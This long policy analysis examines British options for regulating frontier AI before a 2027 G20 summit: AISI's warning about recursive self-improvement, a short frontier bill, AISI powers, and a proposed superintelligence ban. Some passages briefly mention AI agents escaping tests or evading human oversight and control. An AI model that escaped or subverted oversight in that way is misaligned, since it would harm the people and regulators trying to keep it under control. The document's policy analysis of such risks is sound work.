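MPs also asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that "establishing common international principles should precede further national legislation". This is the magazine's paraphrase, and it does not specify how long a bill would have to wait. He may have meant until leaders adopt the compact in Manchester, or only until the main governments roughly agree on its content, which could be much sooner. The government has set no timetable for a bill. Burnham did accept that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not fully deal with the wider problems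 of AI.

### The letter from AISI

Burnham's main evidence was a letter he had received the day before from AISI's directors. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026) wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

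The Straits Times attributed to AISI the remark that this prospect had come a lot closer in recent months, but the official transcript records it as Burnham's own comment. The directors gave a more cautious but still alarming warning that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarises a Politico report.

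AISI had also measured the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own. That length was doubling every eight months in earlier research and in under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At one doubling every five months, AI would be handling tasks more than five times as long by the time leaders met in Manchester. The trend is unlikely to hold that precisely, and task length is only a rough guide to danger, but at anything like this rate AI's abilities would grow a lot in a year.

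The passages Burnham read to MPs could support putting either an international agreement or a British law first. Most of the research that worries AISI is happening in American companies, which is a reason to seek an international agreement. The speed of that research is a reason to act before November 2027.

The letter also affects what any rules would have to cover. A company would be using AI to improve AI long before it released the result, so requiring companies to submit finished models, as the short bill reportedly would, might reveal the problem too late.

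### Why an agreement might come first

The first argument for putting an international agreement before the British law is that British law has a limited reach. Officials in London would struggle to check how a laboratory in San Francisco uses AI in its own research if the company and the American government refused to help. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who led a Commons debate on AI risks in November, told Nation.Cymru that "AI systems do not respect national borders" (*Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*).

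The second argument is that a country that regulates alone may lose investment to countries that don't, even if all of them would be better off with the same rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule is worth 3 points to Britain if every large country adopts it and 1 point if only Britain does, and that lost investment takes away 1 point in the first case and 4 in the second. Britain would then gain 2 points by acting with the others but lose 3 by acting alone, so even a government that sincerely wanted the rule would wait for them.

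The conclusion changes if Britain loses only half a point by going first. It then gains a net half a point by acting alone, and it can still work for the larger gain from an agreement. The loss from the short bill would probably have been about that small, but the loss from a power to delay a model's release might be much larger. So competition is a good reason to wait for other countries before passing strict rules, but a weak reason to have no frontier law at all.

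Developers may also be less opposed to regulation than ministers once feared. Burnham told MPs that people in the companies had told him "intervention is needed", Byrne records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for AI legislation in November, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK. Less opposition makes an international agreement easier to reach, but it also weakens the argument that a British law would drive companies away.

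Common rules would save some work too. The EU, California and New York already have different deadlines for reporting a serious incident, and a British law passed in 2027 might add another. If governments agreed first on what counts as an incident and how to report it, Parliament could adopt the same rules.

A government that hosts negotiations also needs room to bargain. In September Burnham told the UN that Britain would act as an "honest broker" between countries, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Having no national law to defend makes it easier for Britain to compromise. However, the EU will negotiate with the AI Act in force, and a short British law on reporting and access would still leave plenty to negotiate.

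Tax provides an encouraging precedent for Burnham's order, with the international agreement before the British law. In October 2021 G20 leaders endorsed a plan for large multinational companies to pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate. The endorsement had no legal force, but Parliament passed the British version in July 2023, and it applied to financial years starting from the end of that December. The plan also made holdouts less of a problem by letting countries that adopt the rules collect some of the tax that others choose not to charge.

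But the United States never adopted the rules, and in January 2025 Donald Trump declared that the deal had no force there. Five months later the rest of the G7 agreed in principle to exempt American groups from its main provisions. The tax deal shows that governments can turn a political agreement into law within about two years, and that the United States can win exemptions for its companies afterwards. An AI agreement that exempted American companies would not cover most frontier developers.

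### Waiting for November 2027

Business Quarter reports that Burnham conceded the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act, and said governments might have to start on safeguards before it. In the magazine's account, he did not promise that Britain would do so by legislating. On 4 December the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation because AI could threaten the encryption that protects the internet, according to PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026).

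If ministers wait for the summit, a British law will arrive well after it. A bill introduced in the first week of December 2027 would become law in February 2029 if Parliament took 14 months over it, as it did over the Crime and Policing Act. If ministers consulted the public first and introduced the bill after a King's Speech in May 2028, the same timetable would run to July 2029. But this Parliament must dissolve by early July 2029, and any unfinished bill would be lost. A short bill with support from other parties could move faster, but a government that started only after the summit would still have little room for another delay.

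Waiting for international principles also makes the government's threat to legislate less credible. LBC reports that before Burnham's UN speech, British officials told AI companies that they expected full visibility over new models and threatened to legislate if they did not get it. Such a threat works only if ministers could carry it out fairly soon. If companies now believe that a bill has to wait for the principles, they have less reason in 2027 to give the government information they would rather keep private.

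A G20 declaration agreed in Manchester would create no legal duties. The group has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court, and its leaders issue declarations by consensus. At their 2019 summit in Osaka, they welcomed a set of expressly non-binding AI principles that included human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The American and Chinese governments both accepted those principles, and Burnham was asking for much the same things seven years later.

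A second list of principles would therefore add little by itself. The Manchester Compact would be more useful if it specified which companies it covered, what they had to report and by when, and if someone regularly reported which governments had kept their promises. The G20 can also give work to bodies that continue between summits, as it did with bank regulation after the London summit of 2009. Burnham has not said whether he wants anything like this, or whether the compact should eventually become a treaty.

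The most awkward objection is that Burnham is asking developers for things his own government has not required of them. In his defence, he told the committee that Britain did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom", and he presented the principles as a start rather than a British model for others to copy. That answers the charge that he is preaching, but it leaves open what Britain would do if a developer ignored the principles.

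### Could Britain keep its own compact?

How much Britain would need to legislate depends on the compact's wording. If leaders agreed only to "encourage" developers to be transparent, Britain could comply through voluntary requests, as it does now. If they agreed to "require" transparency, Parliament would have to pass a law, because a G20 declaration cannot put duties on a company. The table is based on the stronger wording.

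| Principle | What Britain could require in December 2026 | What it would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control** | No general duty on developers; regulators can stop some unlawful uses, such as misuse of personal data | A duty to monitor AI systems and be able to stop them, and a power to order a pause or withdrawal |
| **Transparency** | Reports of personal data breaches; truthful advertising | Duties to disclose serious risks and report incidents, and a power to demand documents |
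| **Independent verification** | Audits of how companies handle personal data; AISI tests models only by agreement | A right to examine models, records and safeguards, including before release |
| **AI for public benefit** | Compliance with criminal law; conditions attached to public money and contracts | Duties to protect models from theft and limit access to their most dangerous abilities |

Transparency would be the easiest principle to put into law, since California and New York have already done so. Britain would need to define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one and decide who receives the report. It would also need to cover near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes from a test but is caught before it does damage. The clause on AI agents in the cyber bill might do part of this.

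AISI's letter calls for something more difficult, because to judge how fast AI is improving itself, a government would have to know how much of a company's research AI is doing and whether people still check the results. Anthropic redacted material on this subject from METR's report, and Byrne raised the redactions with Burnham at the committee. A British law could require companies to give AISI such information in confidence.

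Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, suggested to ITPro that Britain consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". Parliament could do that without waiting for an international agreement, though the condition might not cover models that a developer kept for its own research.

Britain has the expertise for verification but lacks the legal powers. The AI Security Institute's budget is about eight times that of its American equivalent, which gets around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. 10 Downing Street announced that the latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. But the institute describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks. It is a research organisation inside a government department, and it can't enter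 a company's offices or order anyone to answer its questions.

Parliament could give AISI those powers over a company's British operations, but it could not send British inspectors into an office in San Francisco without American consent. An international agreement could address this limit by having governments accept each other's inspections, so that Britain recognised American evaluators' findings and the US recognised AISI's. Governments would need common standards for evaluators and a rule against developers choosing only friendly ones. British ministers would also have to decide whether AISI was independent enough for the role, given that its parent department has been promoting investment by the companies AISI tests.

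Human control is the hardest principle to turn into a legal duty. "AI does what we want" leaves open who "we" are, and a model that did what a terrorist wanted would fit the wording but defeat its purpose. A developer also could not honestly guarantee control, given AISI's doubts about current safety techniques. A law requiring such a guarantee would in effect ban systems much more capable than today's, which some people would welcome but Burnham has not proposed.

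A more workable duty would require developers to watch for specified warning signs, keep a tested way to shut a system down, and stop if they could not show that their safeguards worked. The British government would then need the power to order a pause if a company failed to stop. Ministers rejected a "kill switch" in the cyber bill partly because people could carry on elsewhere, and a foreign government could make the same objection to Burnham's first principle. If every country declines to take this power because others might not take it, only developers will be able to intervene.

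The fourth principle is partly an aim and partly a rule. Governments can pursue the aim without a new British law, by paying for medical research or buying useful systems. Existing law is less suited to the rule, which is to keep models away from bad actors. It is already an offence in Britain to supply a program in the belief that it is likely to be used for hacking, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that belief against the maker of a general-purpose model with millions of lawful users. A frontier law could instead require developers to guard their models against theft and check the identity of customers who want the most dangerous capabilities.

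It would also have to deal with companies that publish their models for anyone to download. Once a model is public, its developer can no longer control who uses it. A strict reading of the fourth principle, on keeping models in the right hands, would therefore rule out open release of the most capable models. China might object, because its developers release capable models this way. American officials could also cite the principle to justify withholding new models from Britain's AISI again, as the White House reportedly did in September.

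### Washington and the Nordic initiative

The biggest obstacle to a strong compact is Donald Trump. On the day of Burnham's UN speech, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI, according to LBC. He had already written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Before the two leaders first met, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham was preparing to reassure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach.

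The American position may leave room for an agreement. Trump objected to international control, and a compact in which each government checked its own companies would involve much less of it. Burnham told MPs that "guardrails", the word he used, was Trump's own. But if the compact left American companies entirely to the American government, Britain would get little more than a promise that Washington was dealing with the problem, and Washington could change its mind at any time.

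The G20 can also act without the United States. It adopted a leaders' declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 even though the US government boycotted the summit. Burnham could try this in Manchester. He would get a stronger text, but the country where most frontier developers are based would not have agreed to it. He would also undercut his own argument that Britain's closeness to America makes it the right country to broker a deal.

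A smaller group of governments already exists. In September, Norway and Finland led an initiative supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Wingate (2026) reports in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that its declaration called for AI to stay under human control and for mandatory measures before a model's release. Britain did not sign, but Burnham said his G20 plan would bring together welcome initiatives from others, including Norway's.

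Darren Jones, the former cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and said Burnham should have joined them. He thought Britain stayed out partly because AISI has special access to American models, so the government wants to stay close to Washington. That is plausible, since Britain is less free to support mandatory rules abroad while its own testing depends on voluntary access to American models. Signing would also have meant endorsing mandatory pre-release measures that are not in British law.

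Burnham's commitment seems to have grown quickly. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a place in the cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This should make it harder for departments to leave AI to one another.

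The standards that AISI publishes before Miami will be the first detailed British proposal. If they specify what developers must disclose and which systems outsiders must be able to examine, other governments will have definite requirements to accept or reject. They can also ask Burnham which ones he intends to put into British law.

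## What would close the gap?

Britain could have a short frontier AI law before G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27 November 2027, but ministers would probably have to introduce the bill by the end of February. Ratifying the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, would be quicker but change less for developers. A general AI regulator or a ban on superintelligence would almost certainly take longer, and the government has backed neither.

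The table compares the main proposals, roughly from smallest to largest. The last column lists which doubts about Britain each proposal would ease: its sincerity, its consistency, its ability to deliver, or whether anyone has tested its clauses. None of the proposals would add much to Britain's leverage.

| Proposal | Main legal power | Whom it would reach | Law by the Manchester summit? | Doubts it would ease |
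|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber bill's clause on AI agents** | Information about AI incidents, with the details left to regulations | Disputed: perhaps AI developers as well as essential services | Act very likely, regulations possible | Tested text, on incident reporting only |
| **Statutory footing for AISI** | Legal existence and functions; a right to examine models only if Parliament adds one | The government, and developers if AISI gets that right | Yes, if ministers act early in 2027 | Sincerity, a little |
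| **Ratifying the Framework Convention** | International duties on the state | The British state, and companies through British law | Ratification yes; the treaty may not be in force | Delivery |
| **Short frontier bill** | Compulsory testing, ideally with fines and a right to documents | A handful of developers that do business in Britain | Possible, if introduced by about the end of February | Sincerity, consistency and delivery; tested text later |
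| **Lord Holmes's bill** | An AI authority, and duties on businesses | Businesses that develop or use AI | Unlikely | Consistency, mainly on everyday AI |
| **Human rights committee's AI Act** | A regulator with sanctions, bans on some uses, prior approval for others | The whole AI supply chain | No | Most of them, eventually |
| **Alex Sobel's bill** | Criminal bans, inspections and orders to stop work | Work carried out substantially in Britain | Very unlikely | Sincerity and consistency |

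### Using the cyber bill

By December 2026 the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was going back and forth between the Commons and the Lords. At that stage the two Houses settle their remaining disagreements, and members have little room to add anything new.

Peers had tried to add many provisions. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Holmes alone proposed 48 amendments, and Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government opposed. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI.

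The government's own clause on AI agents is most of what remains. Its reach is disputed, and ministers still have to set the details through regulations. Baroness Kidron said of a similar power over chatbots that it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection", as de Wolfe reports, and her complaint would apply here too. Foreign officials can't tell much about a government's intentions from a power it hasn't used.

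Ministers could change that fairly quickly, since Parliament has already done most of the work. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that in October they said they would explore strengthening the "wider legislative regime" as well as the bill. If the clause reaches far enough, they could consult in early 2027 and make regulations that require developers to report serious incidents. Britain would then arrive in Manchester with a modest but binding rule covering part of transparency, one of Andy Burnham's four principles.

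### A legal basis for AISI

AISI is part of a government department, so ministers can close it or change its job without asking Parliament. Lord Tarassenko raised this in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, asking what would happen if a British government in three years' time shared Donald Trump's view of AI governance (Hansard, 2026). He had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that tested advanced models before and after release and advised ministers and Parliament. The bill was unlucky in the ballot, the lottery that decides which backbench bills get priority.

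He argued that a statute would show other countries that Britain's commitment to AI safety was permanent. That slightly overstates the case, because Parliament can repeal any Act, but a government would at least have to do so in public. The argument is stronger now that Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, as 10 Downing Street announced. A foreign government that relied on AISI's tests would want some assurance that the institute would survive the next election. The latest Budget gave AISI £120 million, according to the Society for Computers & Law, but a later Budget could withdraw it.

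An Act could put AISI on a statutory footing and define its job as testing frontier models, but still leave developers free to refuse to provide them. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, told the same debate that AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found. Ministers might worry that compulsion would damage that relationship, but an Act that only protected the institute would not force developers to do anything.

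For the same reason, it would be a weak signal. Even a government that wanted to avoid any quarrel with American companies could pass it. It would do more good as a few clauses in a frontier bill, particularly if that bill also separated AISI from the department that seeks investment from the companies AISI tests.

### Ratifying the treaty

Ministers could lay the Framework Convention before Parliament in January 2027 and ratify it by the spring, if they were satisfied that British law already complied. Britain would then have kept a promise it made in September 2024, which would ease doubts about whether it delivers on its commitments.

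However, the declaration on private companies that Britain must make when it ratifies could weaken its case at the G20. If Britain chose to rely on voluntary measures a few months before asking the G20 for firm rules on developers, any delegate who wanted a weaker compact could cite that choice. Ratification would help most if ministers applied the principles to companies, and they would probably need new legislation to do that properly.

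Britain also can't bring the treaty into force alone. If it became the second party to ratify, three more would have to follow, and the fifth would have to ratify by the end of July 2027 for the treaty to take effect before the Manchester summit.

### A short frontier bill

A short bill in 2027 should require slightly more than the testing duty the press described in 2024. It would need to cover the final version of a model, including its safeguards. It should also let AISI ask how much a company uses AI in its research, and include fines large enough to deter violations. To decide which companies the bill covered, Parliament could borrow the EU's computing threshold and let ministers update it, so that developers wouldn't have to work out a new test.

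It is harder to decide whether the bill should also let ministers delay a release. Without that power, Burnham's first principle, human control, would have little legal backing in Britain. But companies and Washington would fight this power hardest, and a bill that included it might well not be ready in time for the summit. Legislating for testing and disclosure first would be reasonable.

Some peers already favour a short bill, but there is less agreement on what it should do. Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, told the June debate that he supported "a relatively short piece of legislation" under which existing regulators would apply a set of principles. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers would regulate the development of AI and require testing before release. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*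 (2025) proposed a bill mainly intended to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. It would cover only the most powerful systems, with AISI as the regulator.

Harper also asked Baroness Lloyd why the government had changed its approach. She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and existing regulators understand their own sectors, so most AI should be regulated where people use it. In January 2026 ministers had written to 19 regulators asking for plans to support safe AI. Lloyd's argument is a good reason to leave hospital software to health regulators, and Labour never proposed otherwise. But it does not explain why the government dropped rules for developers, since a sector regulator has nothing to supervise until someone in its sector uses a model.

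Of all the proposals, a short bill would do the most for Britain's credibility in the time available. It would impose duties on the companies Burnham wants other governments to regulate, and passing it would show that he could deliver a British law to match an international agreement. Publishing a draft would help even before the bill passed, because company lawyers would attack the definitions and argue that their clients fell outside them, and British negotiators would learn which clauses were weak.

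A bill now would still be worth less than a bill on time. With the same invented probabilities as before, observers who had seen two periods pass without a bill put the chance that Britain was committed at about 23%. If a bill then appeared, they would raise it to:

(0.23 × 0.7) / (0.23 × 0.7 + 0.77 × 0.2) ≈ 51%

That is roughly where observers started, and it may be generous. A government about to host a summit has an extra reason to introduce a bill for show, so the bill's introduction is weaker evidence. Observers would learn more if ministers defended the bill against company lobbying and got it passed.

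### An AI Act and a regulator

Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in 2023, would create an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps between them. Businesses that develop or use AI would need a responsible AI officer, and companies would have to keep records of the copyrighted material in their training data. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed because of the general election that summer. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025 without government support.

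He mainly wants to address everyday harm. In June he told the Lords about young job applicants whom AI had rejected without their knowing it. A law against that would be valuable and bring Britain closer to the EU. But the bill doesn't aim to control dangerous capabilities in the newest models, so it would help Britain's case in Manchester only indirectly.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) proposed a single independent body that could set codes of practice and punish companies. After a public consultation, Parliament would ban some uses of AI, perhaps including subliminal techniques. Other systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone used them. Everyone from the developer to the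 final user would have duties in proportion to their role and the risk.

If prior approval covered frontier models, Britain would be stricter than the EU, where a developer needs no licence. The committee may have had other systems in mind, since its evidence is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. But it did identify the main gap in frontier regulation: British regulators can't test a system before release or block its release.

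This approach would restore most kinds of credibility if it worked, and the public seems to want it. Lord Clement-Jones cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. But it would take years, because ministers would have to consult on the banned uses, write the bill and then set up the regulator. Baroness Harding wanted a commission first, like the one Mary Warnock led on embryo research. The Warnock committee began in 1982, and the resulting Act passed in 1990. That settlement lasted, but AI would look very different by the end of a similar process.

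The government replied on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. It did not commit to a bill, an oversight body or a statutory footing for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ten days later Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check AI companies' work.

The reply doesn't permanently rule anything out, but foreign governments now have a recent official document in which Britain declined to create the powers that would back Burnham's principles. Ministers could have turned down the large bill and still accepted the statutory footing, which was the least demanding of the three proposals.

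Parliament could also legislate in two stages, passing a short bill in 2027 with testing and disclosure duties for a few developers and taking longer over a comprehensive one. Peter Kyle gave up this approach in June 2025, when he replaced his short bill with a larger one, and neither became law.

### Banning superintelligence

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a much more drastic bill of his own six days before the committee reported. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

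ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it could overpower, evade or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed one could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The home secretary could send in inspectors, suspend work, and issue emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had broken no rule.

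The draft would also affect work that companies are doing now. It would criminalise pursuing AI systems that do AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI shapes the goals or methods without a person approving them before each main stage. The penalties are the same as for superintelligence. This may be the most important clause in the bill, given AISI's warning in November that companies are using AI to build their next models. The line is also fairly sensible, because a company could still automate much of its research as long as people keep approving the direction.

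The definition of superintelligence is less satisfactory. A hacking system that evaded the police and badly damaged the power grid might meet it, although few people would call that system superintelligent. ControlAI chose different wording when it worked with Sobel on an emergency shutdown power for the cyber bill. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", which seems to set a higher bar. A court could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model under the two texts.

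The draft covers work only if a substantial part of it takes place in Britain. Researchers at Google DeepMind in London could be covered even if they trained their models on computers abroad, because organisational steps count. A rival team in San Francisco would be free to carry on, and Google could avoid the ban by moving the research there. ControlAI evidently knows a national ban isn't enough, because the draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and convene ministerial talks twice a year.

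Passing this bill would show clearly that Britain is sincere. But it might make Burnham's job as host harder, because the law would require his ministers to pursue a total prohibition while he tried to broker an agreement that Trump could accept.

The bill is unlikely to put him in that position. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, was due on Friday 13 November, but Mondaq did not expect it to progress much further without government backing. Backbench bills compete for time on a few Fridays a year, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that they rarely become law. Sobel presented the bill as a way to make the government confront the threat, and argued that AI safety had to be part of the G20 presidency. Burnham has since agreed with him on the second point.

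### Would American companies take any notice?

Two objections to a British frontier law conflict with each other. The usual one is that the law would be symbolic, because most of the developers are American, and the other is that it would delay new models. If companies held models back because of the law, it would be more than symbolic.

British rules have changed what large American companies do. In June 2026, after the competition regulator introduced binding rules for Google's search business, Google said it would give publishers more control over its use of their work worldwide. Lord Black, who cited this in the Lords, chairs a newspaper trade body and has an interest in such rules, but the example is a good one because Google stayed in Britain and did not limit the change to British publishers. More recently, Meta altered the terms of its new AI agent, Muse, to make them fairer to British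 consumers, according to the Society for Computers & Law, and still launched the product.

The Online Safety Act has a more mixed record. Ofcom contacted 25 services that it thought were at high risk of spreading intimate images without consent. Some changed their systems, but several blocked British users instead, the Society for Computers & Law reports. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to supply information. The site had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay.

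Frontier developers are much more like Google than 4chan. They sell to British businesses, employ people in London and want contracts with the British government, so they would lose something by defying a regulator or leaving. They would not necessarily comply with every demand, though. Changing contract terms is easy, but giving a government an unreleased model is much more sensitive. If the White House ordered a company not to share a model, the company would probably follow that order rather than British law.

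Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British regulator could visit its offices, question its staff and demand its records without help from a foreign government. Smith writes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose AI of its own. This is true of ownership, since Google's parent company is American, but the location of the people and documents matters more to an inspector. A law that applied only to Google DeepMind would be unfair and would encourage it to move work abroad, so a frontier bill should cover any large developer that sells access to its models in Britain.

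If a short bill pushed Britain all the way up to the EU's rate of late or withheld releases, another four releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all, on the figures Smith cites. Even this small increase could matter, because the affected models might be the ones people most wanted. Smith is particularly worried about cybersecurity. She cites a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, which somebody found using OpenAI's tools. Defenders who get such tools late are exposed for longer.

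Parliament could limit the delay by giving AISI a fixed period for its tests, say two weeks, after which the company could release the model whatever AISI had found. Hospitals, banks and other defenders could have early access during that time. Two weeks would sometimes be too short for thorough testing, though AISI has shown with Anthropic's Mythos that it can publish findings quickly.

Lord Young, a Conservative peer, objected in June to a cross-sector regulator because regulation favours established companies, which can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". His objection to that kind of regulator is reasonable, but a short frontier bill would have the opposite effect, because only companies able to train the largest models would have to comply.

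### The calendar to Manchester

The cyber bill shows how long a government bill can take. The Lords began its committee stage in September 2026, according to the UK Parliament, and the two Houses were still exchanging amendments in December, almost 13 months after ministers introduced it. At that pace, ministers would have had to introduce a frontier bill in October 2026 for it to become law by the Manchester summit.

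Shorter bills can move faster. Labour promised a football regulator in the same King's Speech as the AI rules, and the bill to create it became law in July 2025, just under nine months after ministers introduced it. If a frontier bill took as long, ministers would have to introduce it by about 27 February 2027. But the Conservatives had already introduced a similar football bill before the election, while no text for a frontier bill has been published. The international standards that AISI was due to publish before the Miami summit would at least give drafters some definitions, and ministers could hold a short consultation in January.

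Ministers can introduce a bill mid-session without waiting for another King's Speech, which Mondaq does not expect until late 2027 at the earliest. Burnham could fairly say that he became prime minister two months after the last speech.

Copyright is a bigger threat to the timetable. Peers held up the data bill over it, and many would like another chance. Amendments must be relevant to a bill, so confining the text to the safety of frontier models would make copyright amendments harder to propose. If ministers added copyright themselves, as Kyle planned to, they would not finish in time.

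The duties in an Act passed by November 2027 might not apply by then, because companies would need a few months to prepare, as they had in California, and ministers would have to set the threshold in regulations. Other governments could still read the finished British law and see when its duties would start.

The other steps are easier to fit in. Parliament could consider the treaty between January and April, and ministers could make regulations on AI incidents by the autumn if they began consulting soon after the cyber bill became law. The frontier bill could include clauses protecting AISI. The comprehensive AI Act could get as far as a consultation.

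If ministers miss February, the next best option would be a draft frontier bill. They could publish it before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, and a committee of both Houses could take evidence on it over the following months. The draft would have no legal force, and after three years of postponed proposals other governments would be right to discount it. But their officials could finally see whom Britain wants to regulate and what it thinks should happen to a company that refuses to comply.
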